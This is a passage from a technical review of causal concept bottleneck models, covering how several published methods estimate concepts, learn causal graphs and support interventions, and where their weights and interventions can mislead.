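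1. Estimate the average recorded concepts for each label, $\hat d(y)=E[c\mid y]$. Averaging removes the influence of u, apart from a constant.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image, with a measure of uncertainty.
3. Train the label stage on values drawn from these predictions.
4. Subtract each concept's mean prediction, and use the result to rank the concepts for an image.

In the linear case with normal errors, the procedure is ordinary sequential training with $\hat d$ in place of $c$. For birds, $\hat d$ is a list of averages for each species, much like Koh and colleagues' majority vote but without rounding.

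The first test used artificial data with 100 label values, 100 concepts and 100 inputs. Ordinary training recovered the unconfounded concepts imperfectly, even with more examples, and the new method came closer. When the hidden variable and the label affected separate directions of the data, the new method recovered the concepts perfectly as the sample grew. The test measured recovery of the part of the concepts that the label determines, which is also what the method's first step estimates. It therefore assumes that the label is the right standard for a true concept.

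On the bird photographs, Bahadori and Heckerman kept the individual annotations and converted the annotators' stated certainty into a seven-level scale. Their method raised the share of photographs whose species was among the model's five best guesses from 39.5% to 49.3%. It also raised the average rank correlation between concepts predicted from the image and those predicted from the species, from 0.406 to 0.508. The second gain is unsurprising because the network had learned to predict the species averages.

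They also removed the concepts that each method ranked as least important and retrained the label stage. The new method lost less accuracy relative to its starting level, so its ranking of the unimportant concepts appears more reliable.

The method can correct annotation errors in individual photographs. In one, an annotator marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, probably because of the colour of the surroundings and reflections. The species average was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model predicted 0.11. But averaging over a species would also erase a real peculiarity of one bird, such as a white patch on a crow.

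### What the corrected weights mean

In Bahadori and Heckerman's graph, no arrow runs from a concept to the label, so every concept's effect on the label is zero. They still fit the model from image to concept to label, arguing that the statistical strength of a connection doesn't depend on its direction, which is true of correlations but not of regression coefficients.

With one real-valued label and one concept, we can calculate the weight that the linear version produces. The first step replaces the concept by $\hat d=ky$, where $k=\operatorname{Cov}(c,y)/\operatorname{Var}(y)$. The second predicts this from the image, which gives k times the model's best prediction of the label. The third regresses y on that prediction, so the weight is

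$$\frac1k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(c,y)} .$$

The image must predict the label to some degree, but this number does not otherwise depend on the image. In the earlier example with swelling as a single symptom of severity, the corrected weight is 1, the ordinary regression weight is 0.5, and the label effect is 0.

If concepts did cause the label and the two shared a hidden cause, the label would no longer be independent of that cause. In the spurs example with a true effect of 2, the corrected weight rises from 21/6 = 3.5 to 30/6 = 5 when the variance of the noise in severity rises from 1 to 10, but the effect of spurs on severity should not grow because severity is harder to predict.

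With several concepts and a single real-valued label, the data determine only one weighted sum of the weights, because every corrected concept is a multiple of the same label prediction. The bird task has 312 concepts and 200 species. If the second step learns the average for each image exactly, the predicted concepts are mixtures of 200 lists of species averages, and these mixtures vary in at most 199 directions. If the label layer is also linear with an intercept, each species' weights are therefore undetermined in at least 113 directions. Bahadori and Heckerman used a three-layer label network, so their model has no concept weights.

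The calculation also suggests leakage as another explanation for the gain in accuracy. The corrected units learn targets computed from the label, so they encode anything in the image that helps to identify the species, whether or not a named attribute describes it. They do so even though each unit's value stays in the range of the original annotations.

### Predicting each concept from its causes

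In a causal-graph CBM, each variable, including the label, depends on its direct causes in a graph, whereas in a standard CBM every concept feeds directly into the label. If the graph is correct, the model would not use a cough to predict lung cancer.

De Felice and colleagues call their version a causally reliable CBM. The user can supply the concepts and the graph, or an automated procedure can construct both. The automated procedure generates concepts and their labels with the Label-Free CBM method, then uses the Greedy Equivalence Search algorithm to look for graphs that fit the labels. Data alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, as with spurs and narrowing earlier, and the algorithm leaves such connections undirected. A language model with access to retrieved documents then either assigns each one a direction or deletes it as spurious. The procedure queries the model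 ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.

De Felice and colleagues compared the resulting graphs with the true ones by sampling 10,000 data points from each of several published networks. The table shows the number of wrong connections. The count for the ordinary CBM is based on a graph in which every concept is a direct cause of the label.

| Network (true arrows) | Ordinary CBM | Data alone | Data and language model |
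|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, lung disease (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs, protein signalling (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder, weather (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary CBM comes from the search algorithm, except on Sachs. The language model's contribution on Sachs may not carry over to a new field, because these are standard test networks and its training data may describe them. The samples also included every variable in the network, so no hidden common cause could distort the search results. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden causes to future work.

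### A correct graph with wrong effects

Once the graph is fixed, the model computes each variable that has causes in the graph as a weighted sum of those causes:

$$V_i=\sum_{j\in \mathrm{PA}_i}\theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j ,$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ is the set of direct causes of variable i. As in CBM-AUC, a second network calculates the weights θ separately for each image, so a concept no longer has one weight.

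The weights for a single image may not be unique either. If a variable has two causes, $V_1$ and $V_2$, replacing $\theta_1$ with $\theta_1+tV_2$ and $\theta_2$ with $\theta_2-tV_1$ leaves the sum $\theta_1V_1+\theta_2V_2$ unchanged for any number $t$. If the image determines the values of both causes, the network can output the changed weights for every image without affecting its fit.

Predictive accuracy is weak evidence about the graph, because De Felice and colleagues prove that the architecture can approximate any function whatever graph it uses. In their tests, the architecture usually did about as well as a network without concepts. On chest X-rays, it detected a collapsed lung with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a CBM with a linear label layer and 80.0% for the network without concepts. On the Asia data with some concepts removed, it reached 70.8%, while the linear CBM fell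 to 56.0%. The information missing from the named concepts must have reached the label through the weights θ, which depend on the whole input.

De Felice and colleagues argue that the graph and a good numerical approximation of the equations are enough to compute reliable interventions, though they do not claim to recover the true equations. This can fail even when the graph is correct and nothing is hidden. Suppose spurs in a knee cause narrowing, with narrowing equal to 0.5 times spurs plus independent variation. For a knee that scores 1 for spurs and 3 for narrowing, the network can estimate the narrowing from the X-ray and set θ to 3, which fits perfectly. If a user then sets spurs to 2, the model predicts a narrowing of 6, but the narrowing in the real knee would rise to 3.5.

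The weights depend on an image that the narrowing itself helped to produce, but a structural equation uses only the causes of a variable and its own independent variation. For θ to work as a structural equation, it could not use the part of the X-ray that directly shows the narrowing, and nothing in the likelihood penalizes the network for using that part.

### Tests with corrections and blocked paths

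Like Chen and Zhao, De Felice and colleagues corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards, which suits a model that passes corrections in that direction. They used the true graph where one was known and the model's own graph otherwise. Their model's accuracy on the remaining variables improved more than the alternatives' did, and with fewer corrections.

Another test used coloured digits, with all odd digits green in training and all even digits green at test time. Every model failed at first, including the causal one, because the image network had learned the false association between colour and parity. The search algorithm had also connected the two, but the language model deleted the connection, so the graph encoded knowledge that the training data contradicted. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, the causal model identified parity with about 90% accuracy, a larger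 improvement than in any other model.

A third test used a hypothetical manager who hires actors partly for their looks. In the graph, "attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired". Setting "qualified" to a fixed value reduced the measured effect of "attractive" on hiring to exactly 0% in the causal model. In the linear CBM, the same change raised the effect from 12.3% to 21.9%.

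Overwriting the "attractive" unit has zero effect on the hiring decision by design, because the blocked path was the only one from that unit to the decision. A more attractive face in the photograph could still change the decision, because the weights in the hiring equation depend on the image. Blocking a path therefore does not guarantee that the model ignores the sensitive attribute.

### Transparency about the model and truth about the world

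Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, make a more limited claim for a similar architecture. They distinguish causal opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its predictions, from causal discovery, the search for causes in the world. Their model is meant to solve only causal opacity. For example, it might infer smoking from lung cancer, although smoking causes the cancer. Its graph would then describe the model's inference correctly but show the biological cause and effect in reverse.

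The model can learn its graph during training. It keeps two copies of every variable and predicts each variable in one set from the other variables in the second set. A matrix Q, whose entry $q_{ij}$ measures the strength of a connection between two variables, selects which ones to use. Training sets weak connections to zero and adds the penalty

$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big[\big(I+\tfrac{\beta}{k}\,Q\circ Q\big)^k\Big]-k ,$$

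where k is the number of variables, β is a positive constant and Q∘Q squares each entry. Expanding the power produces a positive term for every loop of arrows, so the penalty is zero only if the graph has no loops. At test time, the model starts with the variables that have no causes and follows the arrows. A second version takes its graph from a causal discovery algorithm, GRaSP, which analyses the concept labels beforehand.

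Both versions came close to the accuracy of other models. Averaged over all variables in the face data, the version with the learned graph was 78.2% accurate, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary CBM and 79.6% for a network without a bottleneck. Blocking a path removed 100% of a variable's influence on later variables in every dataset, again because of the architecture, but almost none in ordinary CBMs.

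An experiment with simple drawings shows why good predictions are not evidence that the causal graph is correct. Dominici and colleagues generated the data from known rules. A heart on the right is large, a heart at the top is red, and the label is positive if the object is both large and red.

| Variable | Graph from GRaSP | Graph learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | No causes | Size |
| Size | Shape and horizontal position | No causes |
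| Colour | Shape and vertical position | Shape |
| Label | Size and colour | Size and colour |
| Accuracy over all variables | 99.40% | 99.44% |

GRaSP found the true graph. In the learned graph, size determines shape, so enlarging a small square inside the model could turn it into a heart. Both models have the right causes of the label here, but only the model with GRaSP's graph would correctly predict the result of changing an object's shape.

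On the face data, where nobody knows the true graph, the two versions give opposite directions for the link between lipstick and attractiveness. According to the rules extracted from the GRaSP version, setting "wearing lipstick" to yes makes the model predict an attractive face. In the learned version, attractiveness determines lipstick, so the same change doesn't have this effect. Their accuracies are 78.4% and 78.2%.

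Dominici and colleagues accept that repeated training on the same data can produce different graphs. They think a model has no single correct way of reasoning, and that users can compare the graphs and choose one that meets requirements such as fairness. This is a reasonable standard for checking a model, but a graph chosen for fairness is not evidence about the world.

The size of an effect inside the model also depends partly on the choice of training objective, which included an optional term that rewards large responses to overwriting a variable. With the learned graph and the same drawings, the average effect was 6.9% without this term and 17.5% at the weight used in the main experiments, while accuracy hardly changed.

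The extracted rules do not fully describe even the model's own reasoning, because they leave out information that reaches each variable directly from the image. Dominici and colleagues note that this information can alter individual predictions.

### Recovering the variables behind an image

Causal representation learning assumes that hidden causal variables G produce each observation through an unknown function, $X=f(G)+\varepsilon$, and tries to recover G from unlabelled data. Some methods use time series or data from interventions, and others make assumptions about the distribution of G or the form of f.

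Even under ideal conditions, these methods typically recover the variables only up to order and a separate transformation of each one. For example, the first recovered variable might be narrowing and the second the cube of the spurs score. This ambiguity is much smaller than under GL(K), which can mix units, because each recovered variable still corresponds to one true variable. But it is enough to make a weight impossible to interpret. If spurs have a weight of 2 and the recovered variable equals minus half the spurs score, its weight is −4. If the recovered variable is the cube of the score, no linear weight reproduces the effect.

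*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) uses a small number of concept labels to remove this remaining freedom. For each named concept, the method fits a regression on all the recovered variables, using several features of each variable (such as splines) so that the relationship can be curved. A penalty treats the coefficients for each variable's features as a group and pushes whole groups to zero. The largest remaining group indicates which variable matches the concept. A final step finds the best overall one-to-one matching between concepts and variables.

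Their guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The first stage has recovered the causal variables perfectly, up to order and separate invertible transformations, and the named concepts correspond to the same variables in the same sense.
- The chosen features can represent each transformation, and the remaining noise is normal.
- Features of different recovered variables have correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07, and the limit is stricter for some pairs if each variable has several features.

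Let d be the number of concepts, p the number of features per variable, σ² the noise variance and E the largest acceptable error in the coefficients. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method achieves this accuracy for every concept if the number of labelled examples satisfies

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{64\,q^2\sigma^2}{E^2}\Big(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\Big),$$

where q is a constant that grows as the permitted correlation approaches 1/14. The matching is then correct if every true coefficient group has a size above 2E. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm, so a longer concept list needs few additional labels per concept.

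The bound is very conservative. For ten concepts with one feature each, σ = 1, E = 1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 3,200 labelled examples if the features are uncorrelated and about 63,000 if correlations can reach 1/28. In experiments, the method needed far fewer examples and worked with higher correlations than the theory allows. On an artificial time series with ten causal variables, it matched all ten correctly with 20 labelled examples, using variables recovered by a method called DMS-VAE.

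A method can match every variable to the right concept and still estimate the concepts poorly. With variables from another method, iVAE, 10,000 labelled examples from the same data were enough for a perfect matching, but the linear version explained only 28% of the variance in the true concepts on average, and a neural network trained for the same purpose explained 31%. The first stage had probably failed to separate the variables, and the guarantee depends on that separation.

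### From recovered concepts to effects on a label

Fokkema and colleagues test whether the method finds the right concepts and how accurately it predicts them. They do not estimate the concepts' effects on a label, and the guarantee does not imply any. Even if the method recovered the concept values perfectly, the problem of interpreting a regression coefficient would remain.

In the earlier example with a hidden inflammation, a method that recovered spurs and swelling without error would still give them weights of 0 and 1 instead of the correct 1 and 0. Recovering the inflammation as a third variable would solve this problem, but this is possible only if the image shows it. The assumption that f is invertible applies to the variables that produce the image, and a cause of pain may not be one of them.

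Some methods for causal representation learning also estimate the causal arrows among the recovered variables. Those arrows could help researchers choose which concepts to hold fixed, provided that the graph also includes the label and no hidden variable affects both a concept and the label. Being able to see the concepts in an image is not evidence that either condition holds.
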